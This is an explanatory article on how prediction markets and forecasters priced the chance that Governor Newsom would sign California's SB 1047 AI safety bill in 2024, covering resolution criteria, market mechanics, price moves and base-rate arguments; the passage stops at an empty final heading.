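# Prediction markets and forecasts on whether Governor Newsom would sign SB 1047

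## What exactly were the markets and forecasters asked?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, people bet on the bill's fate in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Others posted probabilities on forecasting sites or their own blogs. Some of these numbers were odds on a slightly different event than Newsom signing the bill, because of the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No.

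The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them trained further for more than $10 million. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported concerns to the state. The Attorney General could sue violators.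 In the worst cases, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for repeat offences.

### The governor's options

The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. He could sign it, veto it, or do nothing, under Article IV of the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia. If he did nothing, it would become law, because any bill the legislature had passed before 1 September became a statute without the governor's signature unless he sent it back by 30 September.

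The legislature could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate (CalMatters, 2024). Overrides almost never happen. The lobbyist Chris Micheli, who went through the records with two colleagues, dates the last successful override of a vetoed bill to July 1979 and of a single budget item to February 1980 (*Data on California Veto Overrides*, 2024). The Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021) counted 8,710 vetoes over the next four decades, all of which stood. CalMatters was wrong, however, to write that the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979. The Senate voted 27 to 12 to override Governor Pete Wilson's veto of a deportation bill, but the Assembly declined to follow (Los Angeles Times, *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*). The Senate had also voted to override a veto in 1984,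 and the Assembly declined then too.

A forecaster could treat a veto of SB 1047 as practically final, because California's legislature usually lets vetoes stand even when it has the votes to override them. About 90% of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told CalMatters that governors who lose an override tend to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted for the override. SB 1047 also lacked the votes for an override. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* gives the margins as 32 to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, and the Assembly vote was six short.

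### How a price becomes a probability

On Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, a Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens, and a No share pays one dollar if it doesn't. Together the two always pay one dollar, so when a Yes share costs 46 cents, a No share costs about 54.

A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects a Yes share to pay 60 cents on average, so she buys at 46 cents and pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 30% buys No and pushes it down. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) prove in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that even traders who dislike risk buy at least some Yes if their own probability is above the price, and some No if it is below. The price settles where the two sides balance, which is why people read 46 cents as an implied probability of 46%. This reading is approximate, since a rich or confident trader moves the price more than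 a poor or timid one, but it has held up reasonably well in practice. On Manifold, the second of the two betting platforms here, about 40% of markets priced near 40% had ended as Yes by November 2023.

Manifold sets its prices by formula. An automated market maker, a program that takes the other side of trades, holds a reserve of *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares. The price of Yes is *n*/(*n* + *y*), and each trade has to leave the product *y* × *n* where it was. An invented example shows the effect:

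1. The reserve holds 100 Yes and 100 No, so the price is 50% and the product is 10,000.
2. A trader spends 10 units on Yes. The program turns them into 10 Yes and 10 No shares, which makes 110 of each.
3. It then hands the trader 19.1 Yes shares, just enough to bring the product back to 10,000.
4. The reserve now holds 90.9 Yes and 110 No, and the price is 110/200.9, or about 55%.

Ten units moved the price by nearly five points. With reserves of 10,000 shares on each side they would have moved it by a twentieth of one point. (Manifold's actual formula is a little more general, so that a market can open at a price other than 50%.)

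Metaculus is a forecasting site where each user enters a probability and the site combines the entries into one community forecast. Users do not trade shares, so they cannot give an opinion more weight by staking more money on it, and they do not lose money if they are wrong.

### What the currencies were worth

Manifold's standard currency is mana, which is play money. In early 2024 a dollar bought 100 mana, and Rasooly and Rozzi stress that users could not convert mana back into dollars. Users could donate it to charity at the same rate until that spring, when Manifold cut the donation rate to a tenth of its previous level. Much of users' remaining motivation came from leaderboards and personal accuracy statistics.

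On 18 September 2024, Manifold announced a second currency, sweepcash, for selected markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) had described the plan in May, explaining that most American gambling law does not apply to sweepstakes, so a market built as a sweepstake could pay real prizes. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the sweepcash version of a market shared a page and a comment section with the mana version, but its trades were separate. Only adults living in eligible US states could take part.

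One unit of sweepcash was worth roughly one dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi, who traded in these markets the following winter, could buy it at about that price and paid a 5% fee on withdrawals, leaving 95 cents. Users could withdraw only what they had won in a resolved market, so a unit given at sign-up was worth less until the user had bet it and won. Newsom's veto came eleven days after the announcement, so any Manifold price for SB 1047 from August or early September comes from bets made in mana.

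### The four main questions

Polymarket asked whether SB 1047 would become law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 30 September 2024. The market opened while the bill was still before the Assembly, and would have resolved to No if the bill had not passed by 31 August. Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's trading records, lists a volume of about $554,000 from 519 traders in 3,360 transactions. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands, so the money at risk at any one time was smaller.

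The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote at length in support of the bill, created the best-known question on Manifold, the other betting platform: *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* He kept some discretion over how the question resolved. A "substantively similar" bill would count as Yes, but a bill so gutted that it did essentially nothing would not.

The header of this market's page shows the figures 103 and 5,994 in sweepcash, apparently the number of traders and the volume on the sweepcash side. That volume is about $6,000, roughly 1% of Polymarket's. The big bets, and almost certainly the leaderboard profits, were in mana, Manifold's play money. The page lists the top trader's profit as 54,125 sweepcash, but that is nine times the total sweepcash volume, and a No bet of 45,192 has the sweepcash symbol in one copy of the page and the mana symbol in another.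 At the early 2024 price, 45,192 mana cost about $450, and its owner could never have cashed it in.

A smaller Manifold market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, covered only the governor's decision, not the bill's passage. It offered three answers: sign, veto, or let the deadline pass so that the bill became law unsigned. At one point before it resolved, it had apparently drawn 35 traders and 23,000 mana.

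The forecasting site Metaculus asked, in *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, whether the bill would "be enacted before October 1, 2024". The question's criteria were narrower than its title, requiring the legislature to pass the bill and the governor to sign it. The criteria appear in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, a mirror market in which Manifold users bet mana on how the Metaculus question would resolve. The 28 traders and 33,000 mana on that page are for the mirror market and don't show how many people forecast on Metaculus.

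### Where the wording made a difference

| Question | Newsom signs | Bill becomes law unsigned | Newsom vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Yes | Yes in spirit, open to dispute on timing | Open until 30 September, then No unless overridden |
| Mowshowitz's market | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-way market | "Sign" | "Neither" | "Veto" |
| Metaculus | Yes | No | No |

The questions differ in the unsigned column. Neither Polymarket's rules nor Mowshowitz's mention an unsigned law, but both depend on whether the bill "becomes law", which an unsigned bill can do. Under the constitution, that happens only if the governor has not returned the bill on or before 30 September, which can't be certain until the day ends, one minute after Polymarket's deadline. A holder of No shares could therefore have argued that an unsigned bill had not become law in time.

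Manifold's three-way market gives an idea of how many percentage points this difference accounted for. At one point before Newsom acted, it showed 17% for a signature, 77% for a veto and 6% for an unsigned law. The two routes to a law add up to 23%, close to the 26% that Mowshowitz's market showed on the same page. The Metaculus mirror required a signature, so it should have been near 17%, but it was at 23%. Its traders may have read the title and skipped the criteria, or they may have thought a signature more likely than the other traders did. Either way, a gap of a few points between two of these numbers is weak evidence of disagreement about Newsom.

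Differences in how the markets treated a veto mattered less. Mowshowitz's market resolved as No on 29 September, the day of the veto, while Polymarket's rules kept trading open for a possible override. In the last trades that Struct lists, Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent. Another Wiener bill from that September, on speeding alerts in new cars, had a market with clearer rules. In Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?*, the creator said that an unsigned law would count as Yes and that a veto would normally count as No, because overrides did not happen.

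Sometimes a market's wording made its outcome independent of Newsom's decision. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* also required the bill to include a "kill switch" requirement. The market's creator took this to mean a duty to shut down even copies of a model that the developer no longer controlled, and confirmed on 23 August that the market would resolve No without such a duty. The final bill covered only copies under the developer's control. The market would therefore have resolved No even if Newsom had signed the bill, so a low price there did not indicate what he would do.

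### Two risks in one price

Until the end of August there was a larger trap. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described the bill that month, it had cleared the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and still faced a vote of the full Assembly. A "becomes law" price at that stage covered two hurdles at once:

P(becomes law) = P(legislature passes it) × P(becomes law, given that it passes)

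In a hypothetical case where the bill has an 80% chance of passing and a 50% chance of becoming law once it has passed, the price should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Anyone who reads that 40% as a forecast of Newsom's decision will overestimate how hostile traders think he is to the bill. When the bill passes, the 80% becomes 100% and the price should rise to 50%, even if Newsom has said nothing new.

The second factor has to be the chance that Newsom would approve the bill *given* that it passed, because the hurdles were not independent. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #78* that if Newsom let it be known that he opposed the bill, it probably would not reach his desk. Passage was therefore slight evidence that he would approve it, and the 50% in the example already includes that evidence. A forecaster who instead multiplied by his chance of approving the bill as estimated before the vote would have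 arrived at too low a price.

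## How did the odds move between August and the veto?

Only one event between August and the veto has dated market prices from both before and after it. On 17 September, when Newsom said publicly that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", Polymarket's odds of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46% to 20%. People who wrote about the bill that summer closely tracked its supporters and opponents but seldom recorded the odds. A dash in the table means that no dated price has been found for that event, though the price may still have moved.

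| Date in 2024 | Event | Dated prices for the bill becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | An Assembly committee amends the bill | – |
| Mid-August | Nancy Pelosi opposes it | – |
| Second half of August | OpenAI opposes it; Anthropic writes that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs | – |
| 26 August | Elon Musk supports it | – |
| End of August | The legislature passes it | – |
| 9 September | AI company employees sign a letter in support | – |
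| 12 September | The press reports letters in support from SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women | – |
| 17 September | Newsom makes his "chilling effect" remark | Polymarket: 46% before, 20% after |
| 20 September | No new event | Manifold: 23% to 26%, depending on the market |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | Polymarket: about 0.1% after the veto |

### August

The committee's amendments of 15 August removed much of what critics had attacked. They dropped a planned state regulator and the criminal penalties, and narrowed the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one.

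Anthropic, a leading AI company, had requested many of these changes. By Mowshowitz's count in *AI #78*, the legislature granted three of its six major requests outright, mostly granted two and refused one. He thought the amended bill would do less good but was more likely to pass. Samuel Hammond, who had said the earlier version went too far, now called it "a very reasonable bill". Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, agreed that it was much improved but still wanted it stopped. Traders could reasonably have raised their estimates of the bill's chances, but there is no price to show whether they did.

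Pelosi's opposition was a reason to lower the odds of a signature. The former House Speaker, one of California's best-known Democrats, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement also mentioned a letter against the bill that several of the state's Democrats in Congress had sent to Newsom. Because it was addressed to him, the letter was more relevant to a forecast of his decision than most criticism, which was aimed at the legislature. But her statement was about the bill before it was amended, and Mowshowitz doubted that she had put much effort into opposing it. If Pelosi were "actually involved for real", he wrote, her opposition would not have looked so clumsy.

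The AI companies then split. OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill, arguing mainly that Congress, not a state, should regulate the most advanced models. The week after the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and did not formally endorse the bill. On 26 August Musk, who owned a competing AI company, called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill.

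Even a complete list of daily prices would not show much about how traders weighed each of these statements. The amendments and Pelosi's opposition came almost together, as did the letters from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two in each pair pushed in opposite directions. A flat price over those days could mean that traders ignored the news or that its good and bad effects cancelled out.

Final passage should have raised the price by itself, because it removed the risk that the bill would fail in the legislature. If traders had given the bill a 90% chance of passing, the price would have risen by about five points, from 41% to 46%. So a modest rise at the end of August, if there was one, would not have been a sign that Newsom was warming to the bill.

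### The first half of September

The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September. That day the San Francisco Standard reported that dozens of employees of AI companies had signed a letter supporting it, though many of their employers opposed it. Three days later The Verge reported on the letters from SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television actors, and the National Organization for Women. The dates come from Obsolete's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, a list of articles by a journalist who spent nearly three months reporting full-time on the bill.

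In the title of an undated forum post, its author asked *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* the bill, a number the author found surprisingly high. A 50% chance of a veto is close to the 54% chance of failure implied by Polymarket's 46% for the bill becoming law, but it doesn't match any of the dated prices after 17 September. The post therefore probably gives a rough idea of opinion before Newsom's remark.

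After a month of endorsements and denunciations, traders therefore put the chance of a signature at 46%, so they thought a veto was slightly more likely. How the price reached that level is unknown. It could have stayed near 46% since the bill passed, or it could have risen from 30% because of the letters.

### 17 September

Newsom first commented directly on SB 1047 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, in a conversation with its chief executive, Marc Benioff. He said he was concerned about a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

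CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that week that Newsom had voiced this concern but had not said whether he would sign. The briefing *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), published on 18 September, reported that Newsom had said the day before that he was still undecided. Traders therefore cut the bill's chances by more than half on the basis of one discouraging phrase from a governor who said he had not made up his mind. Mowshowitz recorded the two prices in his post on the veto and linked the fall to the remark.

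The likelihood ratio shows how much weight traders gave the news. It compares the odds before and after, where the odds are the chance that the bill becomes law divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- Before the remark: 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85
- After the remark: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.85 / 0.25 ≈ 3.4 against the bill

In other words, traders behaved as if a governor who was going to veto the bill was 3.4 times as likely to talk like this as one who was going to let it become law. Even if a governor planning a veto was certain to talk this way, that ratio implies at most a 29% chance (1 divided by 3.4) that one planning to approve the bill would do so. Anyone who believed that politicians routinely express doubts about bills they go on to sign should have thought that the price fell too far.

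The same factor produces different probabilities depending on the starting estimate. A forecaster who had given the bill an 80% chance and accepted the traders' reading of the remark would have dropped to 54%, and would still have expected it to become law. One who had started at 30% would have dropped to 11%.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought the remark was much stronger evidence than this. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the veto had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" and suggested that the markets had perhaps had too little trading. If "obvious" means that the bill had at most a 5% chance of being signed, the remark would need a likelihood ratio of at least 16 to bring the probability down from 46%, which is a lot to infer from two words. Newsom had also said that he was undecided, which left him room to sign, and Ball was writing after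 the veto. A factor of three or four looks defensible given what people knew on the day of the remark.

The 3.4 figure is rough because it rests on two prices from a thin market. In total, 519 people traded in it, and a few hurried sellers could have pushed the price below what most traders believed was right. If the right price after the remark was 26%, as on Mowshowitz's Manifold market a few days later, the ratio would be 2.4. At 17%, it would be 4.2. Any of these ratios would mean that traders saw the remark as clearly bad news for the bill but thought Newsom might still sign it.

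### The markets compared on 20 September

A copy of Manifold's three-way market archived on 20 September shows six prices related to the governor's decision. Three are for that market's answers, and three are for linked markets: Mowshowitz's, the mirror of the Metaculus question, and one on whether Newsom would veto the bill.

The markets were on slightly different questions, so their prices aren't directly comparable. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of the bill becoming law by either route.

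| Market | Price shown | Implied chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way market | 17% sign, 77% veto, 6% unsigned | 23% |
| Separate veto market | 75% veto | 25% |
| Mowshowitz's market | 26% becomes law | 26% |
| Mirror of the Metaculus question | 23% signed into law | 29%, if an unsigned law has a further 6% chance |
| Polymarket, three days earlier | 20% becomes law | 20% |

The first three markets agree to within three points, which is about as close as one can expect from small play-money markets. Each gave about one chance in four. Their agreement does little to confirm that forecast, because all of these markets were on one site and the same people could bet in all of them. Each page also displayed the prices of the others, so the three are better read as a single estimate.

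The mirror, which required a signature, is the outlier at 23%, six points above the 17% for "Sign". In principle, a trader could profit from this gap without risk by buying a "Sign" share for 17 mana and a No share in the mirror for 77. The first would pay 100 mana if Newsom signed and the second would pay 100 if he did anything else, so the trader would turn 94 mana into 100 within days.

In practice, hardly anyone had a reason to trade on the six-point gap, so it could last a long time. Each purchase in a market this small moves the price and reduces the remaining profit, and mana was play money. The most successful trader in the mirror, *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, made a total profit of 880 mana, which would have cost less than nine dollars to buy at the early 2024 rate.

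Manifold's users set the mirror's price, so the 23% can't be used as Metaculus's forecast in comparisons. Metaculus resolved its own question as No, but no dated community forecast from August or September has been found.

These prices may be older than the archived copy of the page. Another link on the page gives SB 942, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, a 61% chance of becoming law in 2024, although Newsom had signed it on 19 September. Either the prices were at least a day old, or traders in that market had not noticed the signing.

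A delay of a day or two would matter little, since the prices would still come from after the "chilling effect" remark, but with a longer delay they would describe Manifold before it. The longer delay seems less likely because Manifold's 23% to 26% is close to Polymarket's 20% after its fall and far from its 46% before. But two platforms can disagree, and without a price history for Manifold this is only a plausible reading. Without a dated Manifold price from before 17 September, we also can't conclude that Manifold fell by about 20 points that day.

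### The last days and the veto

Supporters kept campaigning for the bill after 17 September. Hollywood actors, writers and producers published an open letter in favour of it, which The Verge covered on the 25th. Around the same time, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was one of those bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". Mowshowitz took this as a reason for supporters to keep calling in a later issue of his newsletter, *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*. He also argued that the best closing argument for the bill was the turmoil at OpenAI that week, when several senior people left and the company was planning to become a for-profit business.

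Taken literally, Newsom's description of his own decision was mildly good news for the bill. If the last caller could still change his mind, he had not settled on a veto, and more randomness in the outcome helps a bill with only a 20% chance of being signed. Again, there is no dated price to show whether traders agreed.

There is also no exact price from the eve of the veto, as the last dated figures are from 20 September, nine days before Newsom's decision. Mowshowitz wrote afterwards that Polymarket and Manifold "very much did not think the outcome was certain", which rules out a price close to zero but doesn't narrow it much further. He asked why people who found the veto obvious had not taken the "Free Money". If Yes shares were still near 20 cents, a No share cost about 80 cents and paid a dollar at the end of the month, a gain of 25%.

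Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would be paying attention. One commenter on Manifold believed that the Wall Street Journal had published the story first, and presumed somebody close to Newsom had leaked it. If so, at least a few people knew the outcome before traders on the markets did. Without the times of the trades, it is impossible to tell whether any of those people traded on it.

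Traders commented under Mowshowitz's market at about the same time as they bet. One bought No for 45,192, almost certainly in mana, and posted only the letter "F", internet shorthand for paying one's respects. Another bought 1,000 of No and wrote that Newsom's stated reason, that the bill did not go far enough, was hard to believe. A third had apparently mixed up good and bad news on the price chart, and wrote, "looks like i misread the y axis, up was bad!!!"

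The people who placed bets like these already knew about the veto and were collecting the difference between the current price and a certain payout before the market closed. The size of the 45,192 bet is therefore no evidence of how confident anyone had been the day before. The last price on such a market is also useless as a measure of foresight, because it comes from people who have read the news.

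Polymarket kept the market open for another day in case the legislature overrode the veto, and trading continued. In the final trades that Struct lists, one trader sold 3,348 No shares at 99.8 cents each, and a single buyer took all of them in four purchases. The seller received about $3,341, and the buyer stood to make less than $7 when the market resolved. A few people paid 50 cents for 500 Yes shares, which would have been worth $500 if the legislature had overridden the veto that day. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

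## Why did forecasters disagree about a veto?

Forecasters disagreed mainly about whether Newsom's record on other bills was a good guide to SB 1047. He signs about five bills in six, so based on that record alone, he was likely to sign. Those who expected a veto thought the opposition to SB 1047 was so unusual that his record hardly mattered.

A forum user who started from a base rate of about 15% asked why people put the chance of a veto near 50%, and directed the question to the three traders with the largest No positions on Manifold. One put the chance of a veto at about 80%. Another largely shared that trader's reasoning but said 60%. The exchange is undated but probably came before Newsom's "chilling effect" remark on 17 September.

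### Reasons to expect a signature

The 15% figure was about right. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills the legislature passed in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), and about 18% of the nearly 1,000 it passed in the final days of the session. SB 1047 was one of the late bills, so 18% is the better base rate. Forecasters couldn't have known either figure in early September, and both were above Newsom's historical average.

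The bill had also passed comfortably, with final votes of 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten. The forum post's author took this as a sign that the bill had not been very controversial among California politicians, and thought Newsom might lose something by defying the legislature.

That was weak evidence, because California's legislature passes most bills by wide margins. Most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had the two-thirds majorities that SB 1047 lacked. The trader who said 60% pointed out that seven Democrats had voted No and others had not voted at all, which he considered a polite way of voting No. The Assembly has 80 seats, so a vote of 49 to 15 leaves 16 without a recorded vote. If all 16 members opposed the bill, the real margin was 49 to 31. He guessed that few bills on Newsom's desk had drawn as many Democratic No votes, but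 he had not checked.

Polls favoured the bill too. Opponents had published a poll whose wording supporters considered heavily slanted, so the two sides agreed on neutral wording, and Californians then backed the bill by 62% to 25%. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors claimed that 77% of the state's voters supported it. When support for a bill varies this much between polls, many respondents have probably not thought about it. A governor can veto such a bill without losing many votes, even if it polls well.

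A veto could still have made Newsom look soft on large technology companies, which the forum post's author listed as a possible reason to sign. But Newsom could weaken that charge by signing other AI bills on his desk. On the day of the veto, he issued a press release advertising 17 AI bills he had signed. A trader commenting under Mowshowitz's market on Manifold thought Newsom was trying to please both camps, giving opponents the veto and supporters some strong words about the risks. The trader saw the same aim in his choice of three new AI advisers, one each for industry, the policy world and California's universities. Forecasters couldn't have known these details in early September, but they could have seen that Newsom might veto SB 1047 and still have other AI laws to point to.

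### Reasons to expect a veto

The main argument for expecting a veto was about Newsom's career. Forecasters in the exchange believed that he wanted to be president and therefore needed national Democratic leaders and technology donors more than a state legislator did. He was also easier to blame for an unpopular bill than a legislator was, because dozens of legislators vote for a bill but only the governor signs it.

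This argument had to explain why the same opponents had already failed once. In a companion question, *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?*, the author wrote that in 2022 he would have expected a bill like this to die within its first three committees. He suggested several reasons why it had survived, and they point in different directions for a forecast of Newsom's decision:

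- The industry might have less power over AI legislation than people thought. In that case it would probably fail with Newsom too.
- It might have more influence over federal politicians than over state ones. A governor looking towards Washington would then be easier to persuade than the legislature had been.
- It might have underestimated the bill and started late, or held back because it expected to win at the end. Its defeat in the legislature would then say little about its chances with the governor.

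Several of the most prominent opponents spoke out only in August, a few weeks before the final votes, which fits the last two explanations better than the first.

The 80% forecaster stressed Pelosi's statement more than any other evidence. He thought it very unusual for her to denounce a state bill. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* also says that members of Congress rarely comment on California bills. Her opposition gave Newsom a reason to veto the bill if he cared about his standing with national party leaders like her.

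The weight forecasters should give Nancy Pelosi's opposition depends on why she spoke. Astral Codex Ten relays a theory that she was waging a "shadow campaign" against Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. If that was the reason, her statement is weak evidence of what other national Democrats wanted. One participant in the forum exchange also doubted that her goodwill would be worth much to Newsom for long, since she would be 88 by the next presidential election. But other Democrats in Washington also objected. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the amendments, so Newsom could not assume that the changes had satisfied his party's critics there.

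Business groups also wanted a veto. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces a letter in which eight organisations, including the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, complained that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act. Among technology companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but Musk's company xAI supported it.

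Some of the bill's opponents were personally close to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten singles out Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. This account appeared after the veto and relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, so it is better evidence of whom they blamed than of why Newsom vetoed the bill. But Conway made his donation three years before the veto, and any forecaster could have taken it into account.

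Newsom's presidential ambitions did not clearly favour a veto, because a candidate needs voters as well as donors. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Forecasters who expected a veto were in effect assuming that Newsom would care more about a few people who felt strongly and could help him than about a large public that was mildly in favour of the bill. That assumption is reasonable for most technical legislation, but less safe for a bill that has the support of Hollywood actors and is in the news every week.

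### Which bills were comparable?

A base rate's usefulness depends on its reference class, the group of past cases it comes from. The forum poster used all bills but conceded that the rate for controversial ones might be higher. The 80% forecaster rejected the base rate almost entirely, arguing that the fight over SB 1047 was too unusual.

In CalMatters' figures, sorting bills by date alone changes the base rate by a factor of about three. If Newsom vetoed 18% of nearly 1,000 late bills and 16% of 1,200 overall, then he vetoed only about 6% of the bills that reached him earlier in the year. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded.

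Sorting the vetoes by reason would change the rate again. Newsom rejected many bills over cost. In one message, printed in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), he turned down a new programme for zero-emission vehicles because the state faced a $44.9 billion shortfall. SB 1047 mainly imposed duties on private companies, so that reason hardly applied. Leaving out the cost vetoes would give a rate well below 18%, and keeping only bills with powerful opponents would presumably give a higher one.

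The base rate of an 18% chance of a veto is equivalent to odds of 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22. The likelihood ratio in the table is the factor by which the special features of SB 1047 would have to multiply those odds to reach each forecaster's estimate.

| Chance of a veto | Odds | Factor needed from an 18% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, in the forum post's title | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 60%, second reply | 1.5 | 6.8 |
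| 80%, first reply | 4.0 | 18 |

A factor of 18 may be realistic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 late bills faced opposition as strong as SB 1047's, and Newsom vetoed 16 of those 20. The 16 would make up 8.9% of his 180 vetoes, while the other four would make up 0.5% of the 820 bills he let through. The first share is about 18 times the second. In this invented example, the 80% forecaster is claiming that Newsom vetoes four out of five bills that face such strong opposition.

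The example also shows why the overall veto rate can't settle the argument. Newsom could have vetoed all 20 bills and about 16% of the rest, or signed all 20 and vetoed about 18% of the rest, and his overall rate for late bills would be about 18% either way. A forecaster can therefore infer almost nothing from that rate about how he treats the most contested bills.

The forecasters needed a count of how often Newsom vetoed bills that the technology industry or prominent Democrats opposed. Nobody in the exchange had one, and nobody seems to have published one since. The post complained that the only evidence its author had seen for a higher rate was the Manifold market itself. That is a problem because traders who raise their estimates based on the market price are using the price as evidence for itself.

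The available evidence points towards a higher veto rate, but it comes from selected cases. CalMatters writes that Newsom also blocks bills "because they're controversial or opposed by powerful special interests". The Los Angeles Times put part of its article on his technology bills under the heading "Siding with Big Tech". Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* accuses him of vetoing the bills that would have given consumers new rights. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group with a grievance, and both it and the Los Angeles Times were writing after the veto of SB 1047, the most famous case.

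Bills that the industry opposed are a closer match for SB 1047 than AI bills as a group, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted it stopped. For those bills, a starting estimate of a 40% to 60% chance of a veto seems more sensible than 18%, though that range is a judgement, not a measured rate. Newsom signed 17 AI bills, which would have suggested that he would sign this one too, but a bill that no large company fights is a poor guide to one that three of them oppose.

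Going from 50% to 80% was bold, because it meant raising the odds of a veto by another factor of four based on Pelosi, the donors and the Democratic No votes, which were not separate pieces of evidence. The documentary maker traces a single chain, in which the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li repeated arguments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, members of Congress repeated them after her, and Pelosi's statement came last. Someone who raised the odds for each link would have counted the same campaign several times. That is partly defensible, because Newsom had to worry about annoying each of these people, wherever they got their arguments.

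### Forecasts by other commentators

Few well-known commentators on either side gave a probability before the decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 347* said Newsom was reportedly considering a veto and pointed readers to a way to contact him, but gave no odds. Aaronson, who also supported the bill, wrote while it was on Newsom's desk that the decision was basically up to the governor.

Aaronson sounded more certain afterwards. He wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that the veto was not "a huge shock", because Newsom had given clear signs of it and many observers had warned that he would follow his ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. These warnings may well have been common, but without probabilities they are as consistent with a 40% chance of a veto as with a 90% one. The opponents' letters are also weak evidence of how likely a veto seemed. The eight groups that asked for one presumably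 thought that Newsom might sign, but they would have written the same letter at almost any odds.

### Betting against your own side

The trader who gave 60% said that his large No position was mostly an "emotional hedge". He wanted the bill to become law, and betting on a veto meant he would at least win some mana if it failed. Without that motive, he wrote, he would have bet in the same direction but much less. The size of his bet is therefore a poor guide to his confidence, although bets are usually a better record of belief than blog posts because the bettor loses something by being wrong.

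A hedge like this pushes the price away from what the trader believes. Suppose he thinks a veto has probability *p*, and that a unit of winnings is worth *k* times as much to him after a veto, when he needs cheering up, as after a signature. A No share at price *q* gains him 1 − *q* if Newsom vetoes the bill and costs him *q* if it becomes law. He keeps buying until the two sides balance:

*p* × *k* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*

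If *p* is 60% and *k* is 1, meaning he isn't hedging, he will pay up to 60 cents. If winnings are worth 1.5 times as much to him after a veto, *k* is 1.5 and he will pay up to 69 cents. Anyone who assumed his trades reflected only his beliefs would think he put the chance of a veto at 69%.

Supporters of the bill could hedge against a veto by buying No shares, which would lower the price of Yes. Other traders can correct this by buying the underpriced Yes shares, and in a large market they probably would, but in a thin one a single big position can move the price for some time. Opponents of the bill who buy Yes as a hedge also offset the effect. Manifold probably had fewer of them, since supporters of AI regulation were prominent in this market and one of them had created it. If so, hedging made a veto look somewhat more likely than traders believed. Supporters who bet on the outcome they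 hoped for would have pushed the price the other way, and nobody knows which group staked more.

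## How good were the forecasts?

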